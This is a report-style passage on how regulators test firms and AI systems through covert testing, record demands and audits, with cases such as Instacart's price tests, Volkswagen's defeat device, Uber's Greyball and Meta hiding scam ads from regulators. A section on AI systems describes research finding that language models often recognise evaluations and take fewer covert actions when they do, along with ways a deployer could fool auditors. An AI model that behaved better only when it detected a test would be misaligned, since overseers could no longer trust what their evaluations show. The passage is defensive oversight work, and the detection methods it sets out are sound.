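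The researchers ran five tests, each on a single Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined a video call, or in one test met in a conference room. At the same time, they put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets and took screenshots of the prices. None bought anything. 437 people submitted prices, but the researchers used only 193 submissions because the others had missing screenshots or errors such as the wrong store or the wrong size of cereal box.

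The volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. When prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and up to 23% for some items. A dozen eggs from one Safeway in Washington, D.C. had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Most shoppers at each store fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw identical prices for every item. Some customers also saw bigger discounts than others for the same final price. Everyone at one store could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

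This is strong evidence that Instacart showed different customers different prices. The volunteers checked prices at the same time, so a price change during the day cannot explain the result. Prices also varied among the people together in the conference room, so location is an unlikely cause. The researchers' estimate that the practice could cost a household about $1,200 a year is much weaker. A household would pay that much extra only if it kept seeing the highest prices while others saw the lowest, and random pricing would put it in the cheaper groups some of the time.

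#### What set the prices

Instacart replied that it assigned customers to price groups at random, by product category and location, and did not use personal or demographic data in the price tests. It acknowledged that brands advertising on its platform might use behavioural data to decide on discounts. Gardner and Gedye (2026) point out in *Same Cart Different Price* that the company's patents describe grouping customers by age, income and purchase history. Instacart said the patents used broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows that a company has considered a practice but doesn't establish that its software carries it out.

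The researchers found no statistically meaningful link between prices and the volunteers' age, race, sex, income or use of Instacart. That fits Instacart's explanation. But each store had only about 39 usable submissions on average, so the tests could easily have missed a modest effect. The researchers also had no shopping histories for the volunteers in the Safeway tests, so they could not check whether past use of Instacart affected prices there.

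More covert tests could have narrowed down the explanations. For example, testers could have built accounts with different shopping histories and checked whether those histories predicted the price group. But even well-designed tests would have had trouble ruling out every other explanation, because the software could have used information that nobody thought to vary. To establish the rule, a regulator would need the code that assigned customers to groups and a log of the assignments.

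On December 22, 2025, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected. A few hundred volunteers with no legal power to demand documents had helped to stop a practice that customers could not see, but the volunteers could not find out who had paid more.

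### Test purchases on Temu

The European Commission made test purchases on the online marketplace Temu while investigating whether the company did enough to keep illegal products off its site. In 2026 the Commission fined Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. In October it accepted Temu's action plan, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu promised to measure whether its safeguards work and to examine whether its recommender system, which suggests products to customers, spreads illegal goods.

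In November the Commission announced a further preliminary finding against Temu, this time about its safeguards. According to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026), the Commission found that Temu asks sellers for safety test reports on very few products and does not check many of those reports. Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks, and it often failed to follow up the results of its spot checks.

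A test purchase can prove that an unsafe toy is on sale, but it could not have shown the Commission how Temu handles its sellers' test reports.

### A protocol for AI systems that customers use

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the chatbot on a lender's website recommends suitable loans and treats men and women alike. The regulator should first write down what would count as a failure. "Recommends a loan without asking about existing debts" is much easier to score consistently than "gives bad advice", which two people could read the same conversation and disagree about.

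The regulator then has to choose what the testers will type and which accounts they will use. Each option has a weakness, so the regulator will usually need more than one.

| Option | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Comparing two customers, firms or dates | Misses failures that other wording would trigger |
| Free conversation | Finding failures that nobody expected | Conversations diverge, so only the outcomes are comparable |
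| New account | Seeing how a first-time customer fares | Gives the system no history to act on, and may look like a test |
| Aged account | Seeing whether past behaviour changes the result | Takes weeks of ordinary use to prepare |
| Real customer's account | Seeing how the system treats an actual history | Testers cannot change one trait at a time |

For most chatbots, testers should begin with unscripted conversations, as the British shoppers did, and then turn the problems they find into scripts. Each script needs several wordings, because a chatbot may handle "Can I afford this loan?" well but fail when a customer writes "i need cash by friday".

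A chatbot cannot see the customer, so testers have to signal a trait through a name, a title or something they mention. In the paired test, two accounts would send identical messages and give the same income, debts and postcode, but one would belong to a man and the other to a woman. The regulator should use many names, because any one name may also suggest an age or ethnic origin. The two conversations should start within seconds of each other. BancorpSouth's testers could visit up to ten days apart because the same person dealt with both testers, but a lender could update its chatbot several times in ten days.

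The regulator also needs pairs that are identical in every way, including sex. Suppose the chatbot makes different offers in 27 of 100 identical pairs and in 28 of 100 male–female pairs. The chatbot is then inconsistent with everyone, and the regulator cannot tell from the number of differences whether sex affects the offers. Only a lopsided split among the 28, such as 20 pairs favouring the man and eight favouring the woman, would suggest discrimination.

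Testers can use software to run each script hundreds of times, starting a new session each time so that earlier messages don't affect the answers. They should spread the runs over many accounts and several days. They need more runs to detect rarer failures.

Testers should save the full text and a screen recording of each conversation, and note the account, the device and the exact time with its time zone. With these details, officials can later require the lender to produce its log of the same conversation. If the log differs from the recording, officials have found a problem with the log, as the FSA did when it found false details in the banks' files.

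After someone removes names and other clues, two experts should score each conversation independently, without knowing which firm it came from or which trait the tester had. A third expert can settle disagreements, and frequent disagreements would mean the definition of failure needs work. An AI model could do the first round of scoring, but people should check every failure it reports and a random sample of the conversations it passes.

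Scoring the conversations will probably take more staff time than holding them. 100 unscripted conversations of 15 minutes each would take testers 25 hours, and software could run another 600 scripted ones with very little staff time. If two experts each spend ten minutes scoring each of the 700 conversations, scoring would take about 233 hours. That is still far less work than the 1,000 or more meetings in Singapore, and the regulator could publish the results within weeks. Covert testing is therefore cheaper and faster for a chatbot than for a human adviser.

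### Objections to covert testing

Covert testing involves deception, and its legality depends on who does it and how. In Britain, the FCA's *SUP 2.4 'Mystery shopping'* states that people working for the regulator may approach firms as potential customers, record the conversations and use them in enforcement. The FCA expects these exercises to follow the Market Research Society's code of practice. The wording does not limit the power to conversations with human staff, so it appears to cover chatbots too.

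Outside researchers have less protection. A firm's terms of use may forbid false accounts, and a false statement on a loan application can be a crime. Testers can often avoid both problems. Australia's shoppers were real customers, the Instacart volunteers did not need invented identities, and BancorpSouth's testers asked what they could borrow instead of applying. When a test requires invented applicants, a regulator should have explicit legal authority to run it.

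Secretly recording employees and judging them on one bad afternoon can also seem unfair. The FSA dealt with this partly by assessing firms across many branches and advisers, and its shoppers did not try to talk advisers into breaking the rules. Regulators should do the same, and leave decisions about disciplining individuals to a separate inquiry with more evidence. The concern is smaller when a chatbot gives the answer, but many chatbots pass difficult conversations to employees, who deserve the same care.

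Firms may also object that a test which stops before the sale proves little, since a final check might have caught the mistake. Such a test does leave the amount of harm uncertain. The 11% figure from Britain is the share of tests in which the adviser recommended something unsuitable, and some of those sales might not have gone through. But customers rely on advice when they hear it, and a later check doesn't undo an adviser's breach of the rules. The reviews of past sales that followed the British exercise were the right way to find customers who had lost money. In other cases, the test doesn't need a sale because a price on a screen is already an offer, or testers can complete the purchase, as the Commission's testers did on Temu.

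### What covert testers cannot reach

Testers posing as customers can only observe systems that deal with customers. They cannot see software that ranks a warehouse's workers for dismissal or decides which callers a lender's staff should answer first. They might notice a 20-minute wait on the phone, but not that software had put them at the back of the queue.

Some decisions also require a history that a tester cannot invent. BancorpSouth's testers could state a credit score because the loan officer took their word for it, but a lender's scoring model would look up the applicant's credit file and find nothing for a person who doesn't exist. A tester can describe invented symptoms to a chatbot that advises patients, but cannot test an insurer's model that reads years of health records. Invented résumés may get through the first round of screening by a hiring tool but will fail once the employer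 checks references.

Real people could volunteer to apply, just as ASIC's shoppers sought real advice, but the lender's enquiries may be recorded on their credit files. Each volunteer also has only one credit history, so a woman cannot apply again as a man with the same record. To make that comparison, officials need access to the model or to the lender's records of men and women with similar finances.

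## When the firm can tell that it is being tested

A covert test is useful only while the firm cannot distinguish it from ordinary business. Otherwise, the firm can follow the rules during the test and break them the rest of the time. In that case, the regulator's results will not reflect how the firm usually behaves.

Suppose a lender's chatbot gives unsuitable advice in 20% of conversations, but the lender recognises 90% of the regulator's test accounts and makes sure they get good advice. Only the other 10% of tests can fail, so testers will see a failure rate of 20% × 10%, or 2%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this error. After 1,000 tests, the regulator would report 2% with a margin of error of about one percentage point, while the true rate would still be 20%.

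To notice the problem, the regulator needs a second source of evidence that the firm cannot recognise or control. That evidence came from outside measurements in two of the four cases below and from journalists in the other two.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

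The official emissions test was easy to recognise because it followed a fixed procedure. Volkswagen's software detected it from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

Both kinds of American testing missed the software. Carmakers tested their own cars after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its laboratory (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). The European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, also missed it.

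The discovery came from a project by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group that wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean. It hired West Virginia University to test two Volkswagens and a BMW in spring 2013. Researchers fitted the cars with portable measuring equipment and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and hills. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* In the standard laboratory test, both emitted about half the limit or less. The BMW met the limit on every route except the hilly one.

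The team also ran its portable equipment alongside the laboratory's instruments, so Volkswagen could not easily blame the gap on a faulty sensor. The team's slides, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), list the project award as about $69,000. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

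The road tests did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated. The ICCT had found other diesels that exceeded the limits on the road, and Yacobucci notes that at the time regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using such software. The company first blamed a software fault and offered a recall. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, it admitted cheating in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests, when the EPA and the Board demanded an explanation.

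That month EPA (2015) told carmakers to expect tests under normal driving conditions in addition to the standard ones. With both, the agency can compare cars on the standard tests and use the added ones to look for cheating.

### Uber's Greyball

Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without permits. On December 5 a city official booked four Uber rides in half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) attributes the cancellations to Greyball, a software tool Uber had used to tag 17 accounts, 16 of which the city traced to government officials. Uber denied 29 ride requests from enforcement officers over two weeks.

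A cancelled ride looks like bad luck. If drivers cancelled on ordinary passengers one time in five, four cancellations in a row would happen by chance about once in 600 attempts, so the official had good reason to be suspicious. To check, a colleague could have booked from the same pavement with a private phone and a new account. The public learned of Greyball only in March 2017, from the New York Times. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber then acknowledged the tool and said it would stop using it against regulators, and that the US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation.

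Portland then looked for signs that Uber or its rival Lyft had done anything similar since April 2015, when Uber received a permit. When officers hail a car through the app, a company that recognises them can send its best driver. At the airport, officers walk up to cars already waiting, so the company cannot choose the driver. The bureau found that drivers failed the two kinds of inspection for similar reasons and at similar rates. It noted that this did not prove the companies had stopped. Airport drivers may also differ from others in ways that would hide a gap. Still, the comparison took little extra work because the officers had already done the inspections.

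The bureau also wrote to 60 other agencies. Of the 17 that replied, seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such software on them, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a suspicion had more reason to reply, so the shares among all 60 may be lower. Only seven of the 17 collected data from the companies, and two said they had a procedure for verifying it.

### Air monitors on a published schedule

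A firm can tell when it is being tested without special software if the regulator publishes its timetable. The EPA lets many American monitoring sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and publishes the dates online a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared these days with the others using daily morning satellite readings of particles in the air. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month was above the level of the annual standard.

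Hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the most likely cause. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The gap disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA uses the readings to judge counties rather than individual factories, and a county that fails can lose federal highway money. Local governments were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask people to drive less, on monitored days. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings probably explain just part of the gap. Zou could not directly observe whether officials also coordinated with factories.

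Daily monitoring removes the opportunity but costs about $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000, according to 1993 EPA figures. Monitoring one day in three reduced the gap to less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Random dates would be hard to arrange because people have to collect the filters and take them to a laboratory. Local officials would have to know the dates, and they too have a reason to keep the readings low.

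### Meta and the searches of Japanese regulators

Meta's Ad Library is a public database of the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using it to look for scam advertisements, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025 Reuters described Meta's response, based on internal documents. The story appears in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* and in Carrier Management.

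Meta's staff identified the search terms and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library entered most often to find scams. They then ran these searches repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such material "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then built lists of search terms for other countries to "mimic what regulators may search for".

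Meta replied that this was not misleading, because staff removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the platforms. It also said that users' reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year.

Meta is right that the removals were real enforcement, and they helped the people who would have seen those advertisements. But the searches stopped being a fair measure of the scam advertisements still on the platform. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and the regulator's search terms find 500 of them. If staff delete those 500, the regulator sees a 100% fall when the real fall is 5%. The documents don't show how much scam advertising actually fell in Japan. Users' reports are better evidence because Meta did not choose which scams people saw, but Meta counted the reports itself.

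### How AI systems can pass a check

A deployer that recognises an auditor's account could give it a different model or stricter settings than customers get. This could also happen by accident. For instance, a lender might let the regulator test a demonstration copy of its chatbot that has a safety filter the live version lacks. In both cases the regulator would be assessing a system that no customer uses.

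The model may also respond differently to what looks like a test, even if the deployer has done nothing to cause this. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one example of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have become much more capable since then, so a regulator should assume that they can often spot an artificial script.

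A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning mentions that they are being evaluated. Those tests concerned deliberate deception by advanced models, so they do not show whether a bank's chatbot gives better loan advice to someone who sounds like an examiner. A regulator can test this by sending the same request in the tidy wording of a test script and in the wording of real customers' messages, then comparing the answers.

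#### Checking which model answers

Outsiders can sometimes tell that a service is not running the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial services offering four of Meta's openly available Llama models and to reference copies of those models. They tested whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. For 11 of the 31 services, the answers differed from those of the model Meta had released. These differences don't prove dishonesty, because a company may have compressed a model to save money or set it up incorrectly.

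A regulator of deployers usually has no reference copy, but it can compare two accounts instead. The procedure would go as follows:

1. Testers send 20 prompts, ten times each, from an account the lender knows belongs to the regulator, and do the same from an account it cannot recognise. The two accounts give identical personal details.
2. A program measures how much the wording of the answers differs between the accounts for each prompt, and averages the result.
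3. The program shuffles the answers to each prompt between the accounts at random, recalculates the average, and repeats this 1,000 times.
4. If the real difference is larger than at least 950 of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the regulator asks the lender for its own.

The test needs only 400 answers, which software can collect in an afternoon. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) found that text-only tests like this one have trouble detecting subtle substitutions, or a provider that swaps the model for only some requests. The probabilities a model assigns to each word give stronger evidence, but many services don't reveal them. The paper also discusses secure hardware that can certify which model produced an answer. The firm would bear most of the cost, and the regulator would need certificates for customers' conversations as well as its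 own.

#### Fairness audits that rely on the firm's answers

The problem is worse when the firm knows that every question comes from an auditor. Suppose a regulator sends a lender 1,000 invented applications, from 500 men and 500 women with similar finances. The lender's model would approve 300 of the men and 240 of the women. Before replying, the lender changes 60 of the women's refusals to approvals, which is only 6% of its answers. Both groups now have an approval rate of 60%, and the lender goes on using the unchanged model for real customers.

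Choosing questions more carefully will not solve this. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies cases where the firm may change its model after the audit, as long as the new model still gives the answers the auditor has already seen. The paper proves that if the model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions can estimate a gap in approval rates better than choosing them at random. Many modern models are nearly that flexible.

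The regulator therefore needs information that did not come from the audit. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) recommend checking the firm's answers against what the auditor already knows about the task. They warn against using a public dataset for this, because the firm can prepare answers that fit it. A regulator could take 300 applicants whom the lender refused last month and submit their details to the audit interface. If the interface approves 40 of them, either the model has changed since then or the interface is not giving the regulator the same decisions that customers get. The regulator should be able to tell which from the lender's record of model versions.

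### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to vary when tests take place and who appears to be running them. The regulator can keep its standard tests to compare results across firms and years, and add a smaller set that the firm cannot recognise. In the example of the lender that spots 90% of test accounts, 60 tests from unrecognisable accounts would reveal about 12 failures, while 60 standard tests would reveal about one. Scoring the 60 extra conversations would take two experts about 20 hours in total. Preparing aged accounts may take longer, and testers should retire each account once the firm has reason to suspect it.

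Real customers' records are harder to fake, because the firm had no reason to treat those customers as testers. Volunteers can share past chatbot conversations or refusal letters. The regulator has to obtain consent and protect the data. Many submissions will be unusable, as more than half were in the Instacart price tests. Selection bias makes volunteers' records a poor guide to how common a failure is, but they can still show that test accounts received special treatment.

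Officials can detect special treatment directly by comparing test results with the firm's logs, if the logs record which model version and settings were used in each conversation. They would check whether the test accounts received the same version as customers who used the chatbot in the same hour. They should request every conversation from that hour, because requesting only those from the test accounts would reveal those accounts to the firm. This leaves officials with more personal data to secure, and they still have to check the logs against their own recordings.

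Secret search terms would have helped in Japan, but only briefly. Meta's staff worked out what regulators were looking for from the searches people made in Meta's own library, so a term begins to lose its value once someone uses it there. A regulator could keep half of its terms secret and replace them every few months. If the usual terms find no scams and the new ones find many, the clean result came from the choice of terms. People who know the local scams would need perhaps a few days to write each new list. Secrecy also makes it harder for the firm to challenge the findings, so the regulator should leave a dated copy of the list with an independent body beforehand and publish the terms after retiring them. A random sample of all advertisements would be better, but only the platform can supply one.

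Penalties for treating testers differently are easy to write into law but hard to enforce. Portland banned companies from blocking officials' accounts in April 2015, and after its investigation the bureau recommended fines and the suspension or loss of a permit for any attempt to deceive officials. But American law already prohibited emissions software like Volkswagen's, and the EPA had been catching carmakers with such devices since the 1970s, with Volkswagen among the first. The ban did not deter the company from trying again when the official tests were so unlikely to expose it.

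The offence also needs careful wording, because firms have legitimate reasons to restrict some accounts, such as stopping fraud. Greyball was part of Uber's programme against people it thought were misusing its service. Meta's deletions would be even harder to prohibit, since platforms should remove scams. A workable regulation would forbid a firm to change how it treats people because it believes they are testing it, and would require the firm to log every rule that gives some accounts a different model or different settings. An investigator who finds an unlogged rule could then penalise the firm for the missing record without proving intent.

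## Demanding documents, logs and transaction data

Covert tests can show that a firm treats some customers badly, but they rarely show how often or why. To find that out, a regulator usually needs the firm's own records. A legal demand can cover transactions from years before any testing began. But the firm itself finds the records and hands them over, so the regulator has to check that none are missing.

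### The British motor finance review

British car dealers often arrange a customer's loan, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. In April 2017 the FCA announced a review of this market, partly to find out whether commissions led dealers to charge customers more. The FCA's *Our work on motor finance* (2019) combines loan records, mystery shops and lenders' descriptions of their controls.

The dealer's commission depended on the interest rate in about half of the loans the FCA examined. In the most common version, called "increasing difference in charges", the lender set a minimum rate, the dealer chose the actual rate, and the dealer received a share of the extra interest. If the minimum is 6% and the dealer charges 10% on a £10,000 loan over four years, the customer pays about £900 more in interest, and a dealer entitled to half of that earns £450. A "reducing" version started from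 a maximum rate instead. A "scaled" commission varied within set limits, and a flat fee was the same whatever the rate.

Twenty lenders with about 60% of the market described their controls over dealers in a questionnaire. Some visited dealers every quarter or audited them every year, and others capped interest rates or looked for dealers with unusually high commissions. One said it phoned every customer to check what the dealer had explained. The FCA thought these controls looked "broadly reasonable" in principle but doubted that lenders always applied them. Some lenders checked only that the FCA had authorised the dealer, and assumed that the FCA would monitor it. But the FCA expected lenders, under its rules, to take reasonable steps to monitor dealers themselves.

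Mystery shoppers then visited 122 dealers and other brokers, and only 11 of them (9%) disclosed that they might receive a commission. Four of the 11 online brokers in the sample did so, compared with one of the 37 franchised dealers. The FCA warned that the sample was small and contained too many independent dealers to represent the market. The shoppers also stopped before signing anything, so some dealers might have disclosed the commission later.

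Only the loan records could show what customers paid. The FCA's 2019 report described them as a sample of around 1,000 agreements, but an annex to its *Motor finance discretionary commission models and consumer credit commission disclosure* (2019) gives the total as 16,402. Each lender supplied 10% of its agreements or 1,000, whichever was fewer, so 1,000 was probably the limit for one lender.

#### The comparison with flat-fee loans

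The contracts guaranteed some link between commission and interest, because a dealer who charged a higher rate earned more. The FCA wanted to know how strong the link was in practice and whether lenders' controls had contained it. For each type of commission, it estimated an equation of this form:

interest cost = a + β × commission + effects of credit score, loan size, loan length, type of dealer and other factors

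Interest and commission are both percentages of the loan, so β is the extra interest customers paid for each extra pound of commission, after allowing for the other factors. The FCA found that β was 1.5 for increasing commissions, 1.3 for reducing ones, 0.9 for scaled ones and −0.3 for flat fees. An extra £100 of commission therefore went with £150 more interest under an increasing commission, but £30 less under a flat fee.

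The records also showed that customers with better credit scores generally paid lower rates on flat-fee loans, but that credit scores had almost no relationship to rates on loans with reducing commissions. If the lenders' controls had worked as described, rates should have depended much more on the risk of default.

The FCA then estimated how much extra interest customers paid compared with flat-fee loans:

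1. It scaled down the commission on each rate-linked loan to fit the range of commissions on flat-fee loans.
2. It subtracted this lower commission from the actual one.
3. It multiplied the difference by β for that type of commission.
4. It weighted the results by the size of each lender and added them up.

For example, if a dealer earned £900 on an increasing-commission loan and the scaled-down figure was £500, the £400 difference implied £600 of extra interest. The total came to £308 million a year (which the FCA rounded to £300 million), or about £550 for each of the 560,000 customers affected. Extending the estimate to lenders outside the sample gave about £500 million.

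This is good evidence that the commissions raised prices, but the size of the effect is less certain. Flat fees were most common among riskier borrowers, while increasing and reducing commissions dominated lending to those with middling credit scores. The equation controls for credit scores, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. The estimate also assumes that dealers without discretion would have earned commissions in the flat-fee range. The FCA used its figure as an upper bound and expected a ban to save customers about £165 million a year.

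The lenders chose which loans to send. To check for selection bias, the FCA compared interest rates and commissions in each lender's sample with those in its whole portfolio. A lender that sent only its cheapest loans would probably have failed this check, unless it had also supplied false figures for the portfolio. According to Motor Finance Online, the lenders' trade body objected that the FCA was relying on largely out-of-date information. About 96% of the loans dated from 2017, so the data could not show any improvements lenders had made since then.

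#### What happened next

The FCA banned commissions linked to a rate that the dealer could set or adjust. The ban took effect on January 28, 2021, almost four years after the FCA announced the review.

Customers then sought compensation for older loans, and the FCA asked lenders for far more data. The FCA's *Consumer Redress Scheme for Motor Finance Technical Annex 1* (2025) describes records of about 31 million agreements from 34 lenders, dating back to 2007. An outside statistician advised on the sampling, and the 19 largest lenders supplied records of all their agreements.

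Reviewers also read 4,041 customer files, according to the FCA's *Diagnostic report* (2026). In the 3,333 files with discretionary commissions, they found no customer who learned that the dealer had such an arrangement. However, 60% of those customers learned that the lender might or would pay a commission, while only 9% of brokers mentioned one to the mystery shoppers. The files cover different years from the mystery shopping, but the gap suggests that the FCA was right to warn that disclosures could come later in the sale.

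In March 2026 the FCA announced a compensation scheme covering 12.1 million motor finance agreements. Its *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) puts the cost to firms at £9.1 billion, including £7.5 billion for customers. Three lenders and a consumer group challenged the scheme, and a tribunal suspended parts of it in July. Lenders accused the FCA of working backwards to justify the scheme (Norman, *FCA 'worked backwards' to justify car finance redress, say lenders*, 2026). The tribunal later delayed the hearings to hear expert witnesses and make the FCA explain its calculations (Law360, *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*). The case is due to run from February 16 to March 3, 2027.

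In November, while preparing its response to the legal challenges, the FCA discovered that it had put a group of loans in the wrong category when it calculated compensation. Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026) reports that correcting the mistake would change payments by less than £10 on average. A regulator that plans to use firms' data to set billions of pounds in payments should have a separate team repeat the calculation before it publishes the result.

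### Apple Card and Trivago

Records can also fail to support a public allegation. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that his credit limit on Apple's new card was 20 times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. Other customers reported similar gaps. Goldman Sachs issued the card and set the limits, so New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the bank.

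The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. In March 2021 it reported that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results, and that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if only one of them has held loans in their own name. The department also criticised the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

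The customers had seen real differences in their limits, but unlike the department, they could not see how the bank had treated thousands of other couples. The department's result still depends on which characteristics it treated as legitimate reasons for a difference. If women have less credit history because banks lent them less in the past, comparing women and men with similar histories won't reveal that disadvantage. American law also generally forbids card lenders from asking an applicant's sex, so a regulator may have to estimate it from first names, and wrong guesses make a real difference look smaller.

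Records helped to prove that Trivago, a hotel comparison website, had advertised falsely in Australia. Trivago told television viewers that it would help them find the best price. The regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission, sued in August 2018. Computer scientists appointed by each side gave evidence about the algorithm that chose which offer to highlight for each hotel. The algorithm gave significant weight to how much the booking site paid Trivago for each click. Trivago's own data showed that it had highlighted a more expensive offer over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings.

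Australia's Federal Court ruled in January 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and in April 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million. A covert tester could have found a cheaper room further down the page, but would have struggled to prove that payments from booking sites affected how the rooms were ranked.

### American orders and demands

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has two main ways to compel information. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer questions for a market study, even if it suspects none of them of breaking the law. To investigate a possible violation, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which can require documents, written answers and testimony. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel such a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce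 it.

In July 2024 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey, about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. It asked what pricing products the companies offered, where the data came from, which clients used them and how the products affected prices. Most of the companies supplied or advised retailers, so a few orders could produce information about many deployers.

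FTC staff published initial findings six months later, based on documents from six of the companies. The staff reported that pricing tools could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements, and that the companies had at least 250 clients. They gave hypothetical examples instead of describing what named retailers did, partly because the law limits what confidential business information the FTC can publish. The study therefore did not show which shoppers had paid more.

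In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, about AI companion chatbots. It asked how they tested for harm to children before and after release, approved characters, enforced age limits, made money from users' engagement and used the personal information in conversations. Outsiders could not have learned most of this by using the chatbots. But a company's description of its own safety tests is still a self-report, even when it answers under legal penalty. To check it, the FTC would need the test results and a sample of conversations.

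Market studies can also take years. The FTC sent orders about data collection to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. In that time, an AI company could have replaced its model many times. For a suspected violation, a civil investigative demand to one company is usually the better choice. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the FTC had sent one to Instacart about its pricing software. With such a demand, the FTC could get records of how customers were assigned to price groups, which the volunteers who exposed the price tests could not obtain.

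### What to ask an AI deployer for

Suppose a regulator suspects that the lender's scoring model treats some applicants unfairly and that its chatbot recommends unsuitable loans. Before it asks for any data, the regulator should order the lender to stop deleting logs and old versions of both systems. Many companies delete logs automatically, so a request that takes two months to draft could arrive too late.

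The regulator can then ask for seven things:

| Item | What the lender hands over | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System inventory | Every system that scores, ranks, prices or advises, including any it has switched off, with the supplier's name | Systems missing from the lender's census answers |
| Version history | The date and content of every change to a model, its cut-off score or the documents it draws on, with copies of old versions | Whether the system changed after a complaint or before an inspection |
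| Prompts and settings | The standing instructions to the chatbot, its randomness setting and any rule that treats some accounts differently | Instructions to promote a product, or special treatment for testers |
| Decision log | A reference number, the time, version, inputs, output and final outcome for every case | Who receives refusals or worse terms |
| Staff overrides | Each employee's decision to accept or change an output, the time spent and the reason | Employees who approve everything unread |
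| Complaints | The lender's internal complaints, with the reference number of the decision | Faults that customers noticed and the lender did not follow up |
| Experiments on users | The dates of each experiment, the groups, how customers entered them and the results | Customers who paid more or received worse advice in a test |

The log should include the earlier value of any input an employee edited. Otherwise, a false income will look just like a true one, as the false 20-year investment terms did in the British banks' files.

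The regulator should also ask for records of cases in which nothing seems to have happened, such as when software leaves a candidate off a list. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied about 497,000 records from Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency whose staff used a supplier's software to find candidates for employers. The software returned a list of profiles, but nobody recorded who was left off it. The records also did not show which keywords staff searched for or why they chose particular candidates. The supplier did not give the agency or the auditor its rules for matching and ranking people, or any results from its own fairness tests.

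Overall, men and women had statistically indistinguishable results. But in mid-salary jobs, women were shortlisted at 0.786 times the rate of men, just below the 0.8 that American agencies treat as a warning sign. The records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, and they did not show whether older people had never registered or had disappeared at an earlier stage. The candidate's gender was missing from 24% of records. A regulator should therefore check a few hundred sample records before demanding the full set, in case it needs to ask for something else.

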